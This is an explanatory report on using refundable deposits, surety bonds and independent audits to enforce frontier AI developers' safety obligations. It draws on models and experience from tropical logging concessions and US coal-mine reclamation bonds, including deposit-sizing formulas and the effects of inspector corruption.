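# Performance bonds and third-party audits as enforcement tools for AI safety obligations

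## How a deposit and an independent certificate enforce an obligation

A performance bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a company puts up in advance and loses, wholly or partly, if it fails to meet a stated obligation. Building contractors routinely give their clients such bonds. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for insuring the work of AI agents, lists similar arrangements, such as online marketplaces holding a buyer's payment until the seller delivers and clearing houses requiring margin from traders. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the company and the regulator examines the company and reports its findings. When the two are combined, the company puts up the money first, the auditor checks what it did, and the company gets the money back only if the auditor certifies that it met its obligation.

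The usual alternative is direct supervision, in which a public authority sets standards, inspects, decides on compliance and imposes sanctions. It is unclear whether deposits and audits could replace such supervision or only support it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and some recent AI statutes require outside audits, but no known law requires a frontier developer to post a refundable safety deposit. The AI examples below are therefore hypothetical unless tied to a named law or proposal.

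### Who pays, who holds the money and who certifies

The simplest performance bond is a refundable deposit, which the company pays in cash. For example, a law might require a developer to test every new model for certain dangers before release. The developer pays a fixed sum into an account and begins work. An auditor later examines the test records and may repeat some of the tests. The deposit's release condition is the fact the auditor must certify, in this case that the developer ran the required tests before releasing the model. If the auditor certifies this, the developer gets its money back; otherwise the authority keeps some or all of it, which is called forfeiture.

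A deposit's effectiveness depends heavily on who controls the account. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, a survey of American rules, recommends that an independent financial institution manage it, that the public authority be its only beneficiary, and that nobody change the terms without the regulator's approval. He also notes that letting the government draw on the money at once shifts the burden of proof to the company, which then has to show that it does not owe the money. Normally, the government has to prove that the company owes something and then pursue payment, through appeals if need be.

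In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider large accounting firms, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI model evaluators as possible certifiers. They lean towards combining an accounting firm with technical experts, since neither has all the skills needed.

The release of a bond can depend on conduct, as in the testing example, or on results. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of how to govern AI agents, uses results: the company that deploys an agent loses its bond in proportion to the verified harm. In exchange, the company can lose no more than the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorized limits. With a bond on conduct, the authority can act before any harm occurs, which matters a good deal if the harm would be a catastrophe.

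Cash deposits are one way to hold a company to its obligations. The main alternatives differ in when the money is paid and who bears the loss.

| Instrument | When the money moves | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | The company pays before it acts and gets the money back on proof of compliance | The company |
| Surety bond | The company pays a fee in advance; a third company, the surety, pays the authority after a failure | The company, if the surety can recover the money from it; otherwise the surety |
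| Letter of credit | The company pays a bank a fee in advance; the bank pays the authority after a failure | The company, if it can repay the bank; otherwise the bank |
| Liability insurance | The company pays premiums in advance; the insurer pays after harm | Mostly the insurer |
| Fine | The company pays after the authority establishes a violation | The company, if it can still pay |
| Liability | The company pays after a court or settlement fixes the damages | The company up to the value of its assets; the victims or the public beyond that |

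Boyd distinguishes bonds from insurance by how predictable the obligation is. A landfill owner knows that it must eventually cap, replant and monitor the site, and bonds tend to secure this kind of work. Insurance tends to cover uncertain harms, such as groundwater contamination from the landfill. An insurer pays claims whether or not its client is solvent, so it has to examine the danger closely to set a price. A surety expects its client to bear the final loss, so it looks mainly at the risk of bankruptcy and charges a percentage of the bond's face value. A rich AI developer might therefore buy a surety bond cheaply without the surety ever examining a model, so the auditor would have to do that.

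Financial assurance is the broader term for any required proof that a company can pay for its future obligations. The company's own balance sheet can serve as that proof, and many American programs let wealthy firms pass a financial test instead of buying assurance. Boyd considers the test a weaker form of assurance because regulators must keep checking the firm's finances and the firm sets no money aside.

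AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes AI catastrophe bonds, for which outside investors put up the capital and receive regular payments from the developer. The investors lose some or all of that capital if a defined catastrophe occurs. These are not performance bonds, because the developer forfeits nothing for breaking a rule.

### Why collect the money in advance

Fines and liability come after the event, when the company may be unable to pay. Liability does not fully deter a company that is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 gives him no reason to be careful. Shavell's industrial example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of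 causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

This is common. Boyd cites a government study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms in the United States, 37 of which had estimated obligations larger than their net worth. Fines have the same weakness. In a 1996 bankruptcy that he describes as particularly dramatic, the debtors owed hundreds of millions of dollars in fines for breaking operating standards at petrol stations, and most of those fines had no priority over other debts. A company can also dissolve, or move its assets out of reach, before slow-acting damage is discovered.

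A deposit removes part of this problem because the money is already set aside. It may also be enough to change a company's behavior even if it is far smaller than the possible harm. Shavell compared strict liability, under which injurers pay for any harm they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless. A lack of assets weakens incentives less under negligence, because taking proper care frees injurers from liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. A deposit returned on proof of compliance resembles the negligence rule because the company can save the whole sum by complying.

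Founders who consider a disaster impossible will ignore liability for it, but they may still meet a safety obligation to get their deposit back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an article by an employee of an AI insurance company, identifies overconfidence and a race for market share among the distortions in the frontier AI industry.

If the harm exceeds the deposit, victims depend on whatever assets the company has left. Requiring a large cash deposit would also keep out some small developers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) showed that minimum asset requirements have a similar effect, excluding some people whose activity would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance is easier on small developers because they pay a premium, not the full sum. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of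 causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000, against an expected harm of $10,000. If they buy $500,000 of cover, they bear more of that expected harm through a $5,000 premium. But insured people have less to lose from carelessness than companies whose own money is at risk in a refundable deposit, and compulsory cover can make matters worse if the insurer cannot observe how careful its client is.

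Economists also proposed deposits because people who dump waste are hard to catch. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, traces the environmental bond to the "materials-use fee" that Robert Solow (1971) and Edwin Mills (1972) proposed separately. They reasoned that whatever industry takes from the environment eventually returns to it in some form. A firm would therefore pay a fee when it obtained a material, equal to the social cost of disposing of that material in the most harmful way possible. The fee worked like a refundable bottle deposit, giving the firm a reason to choose a less harmful method. Other economists later recommended such bonds wherever direct detection of environmental damage was impossible or extremely difficult. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A returned bottle proves that nobody dumped it, but most safety obligations involve no object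 that a company could return as proof, so a certificate has to serve that purpose.

### How large the deposit must be

Let c be the cost of compliance, including any profit the company gives up by releasing a model later, and let B be the size of the deposit. Auditors make mistakes, so let f be the probability that an auditor refuses to certify a company that complied, and q the probability that an auditor certifies one that did not.

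A company that complies spends c and still loses its deposit with probability f, for an expected cost of c + fB. A company that violates saves c but loses the deposit with probability 1 − q, for an expected cost of (1 − q)B. A company that looks only at expected cost will comply if

c + fB ≤ (1 − q)B,

which rearranges to

c ≤ (1 − f − q)B.

The minimum deposit depends heavily on the auditor's accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose compliance costs $20 million and the auditor wrongly refuses certificates to 5% of compliant companies (f = 0.05). If 15% of violators get a certificate (q = 0.15), then 1 − f − q is 0.80 and the deposit must be at least $25 million. If 75% of violators get one, the factor falls to 0.20 and the minimum deposit rises to $100 million. The extra $75 million only makes up for worse auditing of the same obligation. If f + q is 1 or more, no deposit is large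 enough, because a violator is then at least as likely as a compliant company to receive the certificate.

The condition requires the deposit to outweigh the gain from cheating, regardless of the size of the possible harm. That gain may be small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, or very large if an early release wins a market.

Deposits also tie up capital. Perrings calculates the yearly cost as the deposit multiplied by the gap between the market interest rate and the rate the authority pays on the money. With an illustrative gap of five percentage points, a $25 million deposit costs $1.25 million a year and a $100 million deposit costs $5 million. Compliant and violating companies both pay this while the authority holds the money, so it does not affect the choice between complying and violating, but it does raise the total cost for a compliant company. Over three years, a compliant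 company facing the better auditor can expect to pay about $25 million: $20 million for compliance, $3.75 million in lost interest and $1.25 million for the risk of a wrongful refusal. With the worse auditor, the total is $40 million. A surety bond would replace most of the lost interest with a fee.

This analysis treats q as fixed, which is probably its weakest assumption. A false certificate saves a violator the whole deposit, so a larger deposit makes it worth spending more to hide evidence or win over the auditor. Raising B may therefore raise q, which would then require a still larger deposit. The condition also leaves out reputation and any separate legal penalties, both of which would reduce the deposit needed.

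### Five tasks of supervision

If this arrangement replaced a supervisor, somebody would still have to do the supervisor's work of setting the standard, gathering evidence, judging compliance, imposing the sanction and stopping any ongoing danger.

A deposit puts money behind the conditions for its release, but it cannot set those conditions, and at present developers write many of them. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published plan for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, penalizes a developer only for departing from its own framework, not for missing a common standard. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further and finds no law that requires a developer's safety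 practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government set minimum standards and hold published frameworks to them.

Auditors can gather evidence only if developers give them access. To verify a limit on dangerous cyber capabilities, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that auditors measure, among other things, how often a developer's identity checks admit the wrong customers and how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. It concludes that such a limit is verifiable but not yet enforceable without a public body that can compel audits and impose consequences. A deposit could provide some of that compulsion, because a developer that refuses access would not get the certificate it needs to recover its money. But a developer with enough to hide can choose to forfeit the deposit.

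Auditors can also judge a developer's compliance or the adequacy of its plan. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what a rule or its own published plan requires. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the plan, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. Suppose a developer commits to testing every six months whether its model can help with biological weapons. A compliance audit would establish whether the tests took place on schedule, while an adequacy assessment would consider whether six months is too long and whether the test would reveal the danger at all. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction but use the term "reviews", reserving "audit" for more formal examinations that typically concern legal duties. If the release condition requires only compliance, a developer can follow a weak plan and recover its full deposit. If it requires adequacy, the auditor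 is in effect setting the standard, which leaves far more room for dispute.

A deposit is most useful for imposing the sanction, because the authority already has the money. But a private auditor has no power to confiscate anything, so a public body must have the legal right to keep the deposit, and a court or tribunal must hear any company that insists it complied.

Neither instrument can stop a danger in progress. An auditor can withhold a certificate while the model stays on the market, and once the company has forfeited its deposit, there is nothing left to threaten it with. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a proposed framework for frontier AI that required evaluations before release. The evaluators, at a US government center called CAISI, could not block deployment, and developers could release a model if the center missed its deadline. Only a public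 authority could intervene directly, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. ARI recounts that the administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

### Which AI obligations a deposit could secure

Frontier AI frameworks give a fair idea of which obligations a deposit could secure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that developers set out how they will evaluate models for severe risks and limit those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Together with the legal duties to publish a framework and report incidents, these commitments provide at least five candidates, some more suitable than others.

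Publishing a framework is the easiest obligation to enforce. Anyone can see whether the document exists, so q is close to zero and a small deposit would do, though a simple fine might work as well.

Running model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions, is nearly as easy to certify if the rule names the tests and the dates. Certification is harder if the rule also requires the tests to be good.

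*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines security to include protecting model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Releasing the deposit when a list of security controls is working is less satisfying than releasing it when nobody has stolen the weights, but working controls are much easier to certify, because a theft may go unnoticed for years. Making the deposit depend on there being no theft would also give the company a reason not to look for one.

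The obligation to follow the framework is the broadest and the most awkward to enforce. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one, which helps if the text is precise. But a developer that writes the condition for releasing its own deposit has a financial reason to keep it vague, because vague promises are easier to keep. ARI reports that, over the past two years, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises they had made, with no external standard to prevent it. Tying a deposit to each company's own text might lead companies to break fewer promises, but it might also encourage them to promise less.

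Enforcing incident reporting first requires a definition of what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that "critical safety incident" could remain undefined, as happened with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, where what counts as reportable was still unsettled four years later. The auditor would also have to find the incidents that the company did not report. The deposit must depend on whether the company reports incidents, not on whether they occur, or the company would lose money by reporting honestly.

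## Deposits for logging concessions

Economists have proposed deposits of this kind for logging companies in tropical forests. *Sustainable Forest Management* (Ruzicka and Moura Costa, 1997), a report for the British aid agency, cites a 1993 estimate that governments own 80% to 90% of the world's forests by area. Many governments lease this land to private companies under contracts called concessions, which set rules on what loggers may cut and how.

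Many of these rules aim at reduced-impact logging, in which the crew maps the trees in advance, keeps its roads narrow, leaves protected and undersized trees standing, and controls which way each tree falls. Studies disagree on whether this costs more than conventional logging, but loggers have been slow to adopt it, and governments struggle to enforce the rules across large, remote concessions.

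### Why a timber tax does not reward careful logging

Governments have traditionally regulated loggers through direct restrictions and taxes on the volume of timber or the area logged. *The Complier Pays Principle*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Leruth, Paris and Ruzicka (2000), argued that such taxes neither reinforce conventional regulation nor substitute for it, and can even make logging less sustainable. One reason is that environmental damage depends only weakly on how much timber a logger takes (summarized in Kuusela, Amacher and Moeltner, *Performance Bonds in Tropical Timber Concessions*, 2012).

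Suppose a logging company takes 20 cubic meters of timber from a hectare and pays a tax of $10 per cubic meter. It owes $200 whether its crew works carefully or bulldozes the young trees. If careful work costs an extra $100, the tax does nothing to offset it. The company may even try to recover the $200 by switching to a cheaper, more destructive method. Climate Investment Funds' *Letting Commodity Tax Rates Vary with the Sustainability of Production Management* adds that some taxes encourage companies to turn marginal forest into farmland.

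With a deposit of $120 per hectare, a careless logger would save $100 but forfeit $120. Leruth and colleagues base their proposal for a bond on the reasoning behind the Faustmann formula, which values forest land by all the harvests it will ever yield. A logger whose lease ends after one harvest has little reason to care about later ones, but it has at least some if the return of its deposit depends on the state of the forest when it leaves.

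### One inspection at the end

In the journal version of their paper, Leruth and colleagues (2001) also expected a bond to reduce monitoring costs, mainly because the government could rely on a final inspection. A single visit after the harvest can settle how much of the deposit to return, whereas without a deposit the government needs inspectors in the forest while the crews are working. The deposit also gives the logger a reason to request that visit and document its work. In principle, the saving is available whether the inspector is a government forester or a private certifier.

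A single visit is enough only if careless logging leaves traces. Stumps and roads remain visible for years, but an inspector may struggle to tell afterwards whether the crew planned its work. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, considers a concession's boundaries easy to monitor through spot checks every two to five years or inspection from aircraft. It is more cautious about management plans, because officials can evaluate them on paper but cannot rely on them without checks on the ground.

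In his doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays in Natural Resource and Environmental Economics*, Kuusela (2013) notes that a single pass-or-fail decision has worked for replanting forests and closing mines, where the regulator waits until the work is adequate. He considers it less suitable for reduced-impact logging, which consists of many steps before and during the harvest. Loggers can't repeat those steps once the trees are down, and they may distrust a scheme in which all their earlier work depends on the last inspection. He therefore favors a sliding scale, under which the logger forfeits more of its deposit the further it falls short. This seems fairer, but the inspector must measure how far the logger complied, which is harder than deciding whether it passed.

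### Early simulations

The first computer simulations were encouraging. In *Promoting Better Logging Practices in Tropical Forests*, Boscolo and Vincent (2000) modeled a Malaysian rainforest in which loggers chose a logging technology and decided whether to obey limits on the diameter of the trees they cut. They compared the usual recommendations: longer concessions, renewal conditional on good practice, and performance bonds. According to a World Bank working paper of the same title, they also varied timber fees and discount rates, and measured the effects on carbon storage, biodiversity, and the economics of logging. They found that conditional renewal and bonds were both "potent instruments" for improving loggers' behavior.

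Macpherson and three co-authors ran a similar exercise for the Brazilian Amazon in 2010, using data mostly from the eastern part. They compared bonds with renewability audits, which are inspections that determine whether a logger keeps its concession. Where enforcement was weak, audits were unlikely to produce full compliance, and bonds looked more promising. This makes sense if loggers care more about money they have already paid than about a lease they might lose years later. According to Kuusela, Macpherson's team found that full compliance required a bond of about $200 per hectare.

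These results come from models, in which loggers respond to incentives exactly as the equations assume. Kuusela also objects that neither team examined whether loggers could raise the deposit or governments would return it.

### How much compliance a deposit can buy

Kuusela and colleagues built a simple model of the first problem. Let x be the share of the reduced-impact rules that a logger follows, from 0 to 1. Following them costs

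c(x) = 100x²

dollars per hectare, so full compliance costs $100. The first half of the rules costs only $25 and the second half costs $75, because preparatory work such as mapping is cheap while leaving the most valuable trees standing is expensive.

The logger must post a deposit of B dollars per hectare before it starts. Raising that money costs 0.15B + 5, which represents interest of 15% and a fixed borrowing cost of $5. The logger will accept the concession only if this cost is at most $15, so

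0.15B + 5 ≤ 15, which gives B ≤ 66.7.

A logger that ignores every rule loses its whole deposit, which is at most $66.7, so it will never spend more than that on compliance. Setting the cost of compliance, 100x², equal to 66.7 gives x ≈ 0.82, or about 82% compliance with the largest deposit the logger can post.

With a target of exactly 82%, the logger would be indifferent between complying and doing nothing, since both cost $66.7. Kuusela and colleagues therefore set the target slightly lower, at 77%, which costs about $59 to reach and makes complying cheaper than losing the deposit.

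The result also depends on how the government deducts money for partial compliance. The simplest method is to refund the deposit in proportion to compliance, so a logger that follows half the rules gets half its deposit back. The logger would then choose the share of rules to follow, x, that minimizes 100x² + 66.7(1 − x), which is about 33%. Beyond that point, following each further rule costs more than the refund it earns. Full compliance under this method would require a deposit of $200, about the same as the figure from Macpherson's team, which calibrated its model separately. Kuusela and colleagues get much more compliance from the same $66.7 by matching the deductions to the logger's own costs, so that stopping early never saves the logger money.

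To do this, the government has to know those costs. They consider this realistic for logging, since the requirements and their costs are common knowledge in the industry. It would be much harder for frontier AI, where a large part of the cost may be the profit a developer gives up by delaying a release.

### Why going further takes a subsidy

Full compliance costs $100, but the logger has only $66.7 at stake. Changing the schedule of deductions cannot close this $33.3 gap, because the government cannot keep more than the whole deposit. If the government demanded a larger deposit, the logger would turn down the concession.

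The government can instead add a reward for compliance. If it paid a fully compliant logger $33.3 on top of the returned deposit, complying would cost the logger a net $66.7, the same as ignoring the rules. Kuusela and colleagues calculate a subsidy of $43, which includes a margin to make compliance clearly the better choice. With that subsidy, the logger spends $100 on compliance, receives $43, and ends up about $10 better off than if it had forfeited its deposit.

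They also mention subsidizing the cost of borrowing, which looks far cheaper on their figures. A deposit of $100 costs $20 to raise, only $5 more than the logger will accept, so a payment of slightly over $5 per hectare would be enough. But small loggers in many tropical countries lack the collateral to get a loan at all, and paying part of their interest would not help them. A public guarantee might, but the government would then be backing the money meant to discipline the logger.

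The model probably understates the difficulty of attracting loggers. In the model, their decision to take part depends only on the cost of raising money for the deposit, not on the $100 cost of compliance. Large multinational companies can also raise money more easily than local ones, and Kuusela notes that a government might set a high deposit to favor the richest or best-connected bidders.

### When the government may not repay

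A deposit requires the logging company to trust the authority that receives it. Governments in some timber-producing countries may be unable to return the money because of a fiscal crisis or political turmoil, or may take so long that the company cannot count on getting it back. Kuusela cites a prediction that Brazilian loggers would be highly suspicious of deposits because they distrust public institutions.

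He extends the model by assuming that the government keeps the whole deposit with probability r, whether or not the logger complied. This weakens the incentive in the same way as an auditor who wrongly refuses certificates, because a logger that may lose its deposit anyway gains less by complying. The deposit needed for full compliance rises from $100 to $100/(1 − r). If r is 30%, that is $143.

The risk also makes the deposit more expensive to fund, since lenders charge more when the government may not repay it. Even if the logger is willing to bear a cost of $25 instead of $15, the largest deposit it can post falls from $133 to $83. Because the risk also increases the deposit the government needs, Kuusela finds that full compliance becomes impossible for this logger once r exceeds 12%. If the government ignores a 30% risk when it sets its deductions, compliance in his example falls to zero.

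Kuusela then returns to a government that always repays the deposit but does not always notice violations. It always detects a logger that ignores every rule, but has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting one that falls slightly short of full compliance. The table uses the formulas and results from his model to show how each problem affects the deposit, with all amounts in dollars per hectare.

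| Situation | Most the logger will pay to raise the deposit | Deposit needed for full compliance | Largest deposit the logger can post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable government, perfect detection | 15 | 100 | 67 |
| Reliable government, perfect detection | 25 | 100 | 133 |
| 30% risk that the government keeps the money | 25 | 143 | 83 |
| Imperfect detection | 25 | 183 | 133 |
| Imperfect detection | 15 | 183 | 67 |

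Full compliance without a subsidy is possible only in the second row. Kuusela calculates that, with imperfect detection, the government would have to add $50 per hectare for the logger that accepts a cost of $25, and $117 for the one that accepts $15. The money could come from REDD+, an international program that pays developing countries to protect the carbon in their forests. He warns that the sums could be much higher than REDD+ supporters expect.

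Some of these problems have institutional solutions. Boyd recommends that an independent financial institution hold the account, which would reduce the risk that a government spends the money, and Kuusela expects international bodies to pay more reliably. Detection is harder to improve at low cost. He points out that a government aiming for a higher standard must hire more experts to check that it is met, which uses up some of the savings that made the deposit attractive.

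### The Philippines and Malaysia

The Philippines and Malaysia tried performance bonds for logging concessions in the 1990s, and Kuusela and colleagues describe the results as disappointing. They give no details of the Malaysian trial, so this section mostly covers the Philippines.

The Philippine scheme, the Forest Guarantee Bond, was meant to imitate private ownership of forests, which the constitution prevented. It would give companies secure leases and make them lose money if they managed the forest badly. The companies would manage and protect the land, while the government would regulate and enforce. The scheme's designers also hoped to simplify monitoring.

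Ruzicka and Moura Costa list several flaws that observers noticed early on. The surety bond was non-refundable, so a company that complied only avoided a forfeiture. The government kept collecting its usual timber charges on top of the bond, which added to the burden on a struggling industry and left companies less cash to invest in the forest. Leases were so short that most companies could expect only one harvest and had little reason to improve the land afterward. Other rules often made planting a single species more profitable than restoring a damaged forest, because plantation wood was exempt from forest charges and could be exported freely, while logs from natural forests faced royalties and an export ban.

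The government's work also fell short. The scheme needed money for mapping, zoning and auditing, either from forest taxes or from the winning bidders. A new, more business-friendly government awarded leases faster in 1994, often without adequate zoning, management plans or competition. After a growing number of reports that companies were using the scheme to log the last well-stocked forests, the environment department suspended it in 1995 pending a review. Two years later, the vast majority of the leases were for tree plantations on already deforested land, and these leases required no bond.

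There are two main explanations for the disappointing results in the two countries. Moura Costa argued in 1999 that the initial deposits were too low. Ruzicka argued in 2010 that nobody had ever properly tried performance bonds for logging. Ruzicka is not neutral, since he helped write the IMF proposal, and people can make the same excuse for almost any failed policy. However, a good deal of evidence from the Philippines supports him. The scheme there had problems that larger bonds would not have fixed: few leases carried a bond, no compliant logger got money back, and officials awarded leases without the plans they would have needed to judge compliance.

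The Philippine trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a well-designed refundable deposit would work, and more about what a deposit needs from the state. The government had not done enough zoning, planning or auditing when the companies put up their guarantees, and the prospect of forfeiture did not prevent the abuses. This is discouraging but limited evidence on whether deposits could replace supervision.

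### Bribery and extortion

Whoever decides whether to release a deposit controls a large sum of other people's money. In *Enforcing the rules in timber concessions*, Kuusela, Amacher and Moeltner (2017) studied what happens when that person is corrupt. They distinguish collusive from non-collusive corruption. In collusive corruption, an inspector and a logger that broke the rules cheat the government together, typically with a bribe for a false certificate. The standard example of non-collusive corruption is extortion, in which an inspector threatens to fail a logger that complied unless it pays. Kuusela and colleagues find that the risk of corrupt confiscation can seriously limit the range of workable deposits, and that the two kinds of corruption have different effects.

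As a hypothetical example, take the logger that will pay up to $25 per hectare to raise the money for its deposit, and suppose that it follows either all the rules, at a cost of $100, or none. With an honest inspector, any deposit between $100 and $133 works. A smaller one would not deter violations, and the logger could not afford a larger one.

Now suppose 30% of inspectors are corrupt and will certify a violator in exchange for half its deposit. A violator loses the full deposit if the inspector is honest and half if the inspector is corrupt, so it loses 85% on average. The minimum deposit that deters violations rises to about $118. The maximum stays at $133, because collusion costs an honest logger nothing.

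Extortion raises the minimum deposit and can lower the maximum. Suppose that the corrupt 30% of inspectors take no bribes from violators but demand 10% of the deposit from loggers that complied. A compliant logger now expects to lose 3% of its deposit, which makes compliance less worthwhile and raises the minimum to about $103. If the logger counts that loss as part of the cost of posting the deposit, the maximum also falls, to about $111. If the inspectors demanded 20%, the minimum would be $106 and the maximum $95, so no deposit would work.

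Collusion can make the government want a larger deposit, while extortion makes honest companies less willing to post one. If the government responds to widespread violations by raising the deposit, it may drive away the loggers that intended to comply.

A larger deposit also makes a violator willing to pay more for a false certificate. Suppose a logger deposits $100 per hectare on a 10,000-hectare concession, or $1 million in total. If it broke the rules, it would pay any bribe below $1 million to get the deposit back. Suppose also that the inspector, who could lose his job or go to prison, would not accept less than $300,000. Any bribe between $300,000 and $1 million then leaves both of them better off. A $200,000 deposit would prevent such a deal, but it would not deter a logger that saves $1 million by breaking the rules.

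Doubling the deposit to $2 million doubles the largest bribe the logger would pay but doesn't change the inspector's risk. The effect depends on how they bargain. If the inspector accepts the minimum, the logger's real penalty is $300,000 however large the deposit is, and it will keep breaking the rules. If they split the gain equally, the bribe rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of deposit, so the government would need a deposit of $1.7 million to make the bribe equal the $1 million the logger saves.

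A larger deposit also makes extortion by inspectors more lucrative, because a compliant logger will pay more to recover it. A government could make corruption riskier for inspectors by sending a second inspector to recheck some concessions, or by letting loggers appeal to an independent body. It could also pay inspectors from a fund that loggers do not control. These measures would let a smaller deposit be just as effective, but they require more public staff and money, which Leruth and colleagues hoped to save by relying on a final inspection.

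## Clean-up bonds for mines and oil wells in the United States

The United States used performance bonds long before other countries tried them for logging. The federal government set bond amounts for oil and gas wells on its own land as early as 1951, and the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies nationwide to post a bond before they mine. These bonds secure the companies' duty to clean up. Coal companies must restore the land they dig up, which the law calls reclamation, and oil companies must plug their wells and restore the site.

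### How a coal bond works

eCFR's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983), part of the government's online code of regulations, sets out the detailed rules. A company applies for a mining permit and submits a plan for restoring the land. After the regulator, usually a state agency, approves the application, the company must file its bond before it can receive the permit. It cannot disturb the ground until the regulator accepts the bond. The operator of a large mine can bond one section at a time, as long as it adds to the bond before moving on to the next.

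The regulator sets the amount of the bond. It considers the company's cost estimate but does not have to accept it, and it allows for anything that would make restoration harder, such as steep ground or poor conditions for plants. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to complete the restoration plan itself if the company abandons it, and the regulator adjusts the amount as the mine grows or costs change. Companies must also carry liability insurance for injuries and property damage, so the bond only has to cover the predictable work of restoration.

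A bond of this size usually exceeds what a company could save by neglecting the land. Suppose restoration would cost the company $10 million and the regulator $12 million. By the formula in the first section, a $12 million bond makes compliance worthwhile as long as the inspector's two error rates add up to no more than about 17%. The regulator only needs to know what a contractor would charge, whereas the government in Kuusela's logging model needs to know the company's profits and private costs.

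The company gets its money back in stages.

| Stage | Work the company must complete | Amount released |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Filling and regrading the land, and controlling drainage | 60% of the bond |
| Phase II | Establishing plants on the regraded land | A further part, as long as the rest would pay a third party to replant |
| Phase III | Everything else in the permit, once the period of responsibility has ended | The remainder |

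The period of responsibility is normally five years, or ten in drier regions, because plants that look healthy in their first spring may die in the next drought. States can keep more of the money. In North Dakota, the company gets back 40% after grading and drainage work and another 20% after it spreads the topsoil and subsoil (Welch 2021, *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements*). The state keeps enough to pay for replanting during the ten years that follow.

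Staged release avoids much of the problem that Kuusela saw in a single final inspection. The regulator checks each job while the evidence is still visible, and a company with a $10 million bond can recover $6 million years before the final inspection. But the regulator then holds only $4 million, so it depends heavily on having judged the early work correctly.

A forfeited coal bond pays for the clean-up and is not meant as a punishment. Before taking the money, the regulator must tell the company and its surety how they can avoid forfeiture, for instance by agreeing to a schedule for finishing the work. If the bond is forfeited, the regulator must spend the money on the restoration plan, return any surplus and hold the company liable for any shortfall.

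### A public inspector decides

The regulator, not a private certifier, decides whether a coal company gets its money back. The company submits a notarized statement that it has done the clean-up work, advertises its application in a local newspaper for four weeks, and writes to neighboring landowners, local governments and water companies. The regulator then has 30 days, weather permitting, to inspect the site, and the landowner can attend. The inspector assesses how difficult the remaining work is, whether the mine is polluting water or probably will, and how much it would cost to stop the pollution.

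People whose legal interests are at stake can object and ask for a public hearing, at which the regulator can compel witnesses and documents. If the regulator refuses to release the money, it must explain why and recommend what the company should fix. Congress intended public officials to do this work. According to a legislative history by OSMRE, the federal office that oversees coal mining, a House committee wrote in 1975 that the 60% release should rest on "the regulatory authority's inspection and assessment".

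Private professionals have a smaller role. An accountant may have to examine a company's finances and an appraiser may have to value any property it pledges, but neither certifies the land. Coal mining therefore offers plenty of experience with staged bonds but very little with private certificates. The public procedure may also protect against the bribery and extortion that Kuusela and colleagues studied in logging, because neighbors can challenge a corrupt inspector's false finding.

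### Self-bonds and bond pools

A regulator may accept a coal company's self-bond, which is its own promise to pay, with no surety or collateral behind it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared coal with other mining, oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that self-bonds were allowed only for surface coal mining.

To qualify for self-bonding, a company needs at least five years in business and evidence of financial strength, such as a credit rating of A or a tangible net worth of at least $10 million with limited debt. Its self-bonds cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. If it stops meeting these tests, it must notify the regulator and post another kind of bond within 90 days. A company that fails to do so must eventually stop mining and start restoring the land.

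The weakness is in the last step. A company usually fails the tests because it is running out of money, which is also when sureties are least willing to issue it a bond. If the regulator closes the mine, the company loses the income that would have paid for the restoration.

This problem became serious when three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. *New report finds that only coal companies have the ability to self-bond*, by the campaign group Clean Energy Action, estimates that coal bankruptcies since 2015 have put billions of dollars of self-bonds at risk. Taxpayers did not necessarily lose that much, since a bankrupt company may keep mining and replace its self-bonds as it reorganizes. But regulators had accepted promises that were worth least when a company could not pay for clean-up, which is the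 situation the bonds were supposed to cover.

The federal government began reviewing self-bonding in 2016, Courthouse News reported. Regulators reported holding about $10.2 billion in assurances of all kinds in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). *Taxpayer exposure to U.S. coal reclamation costs run deep*, an analysis by the energy finance institute IEEFA, attributes $8 billion of this (76%) to sureties and $1.2 billion (12%) to self-bonds, including $426 million in Wyoming.

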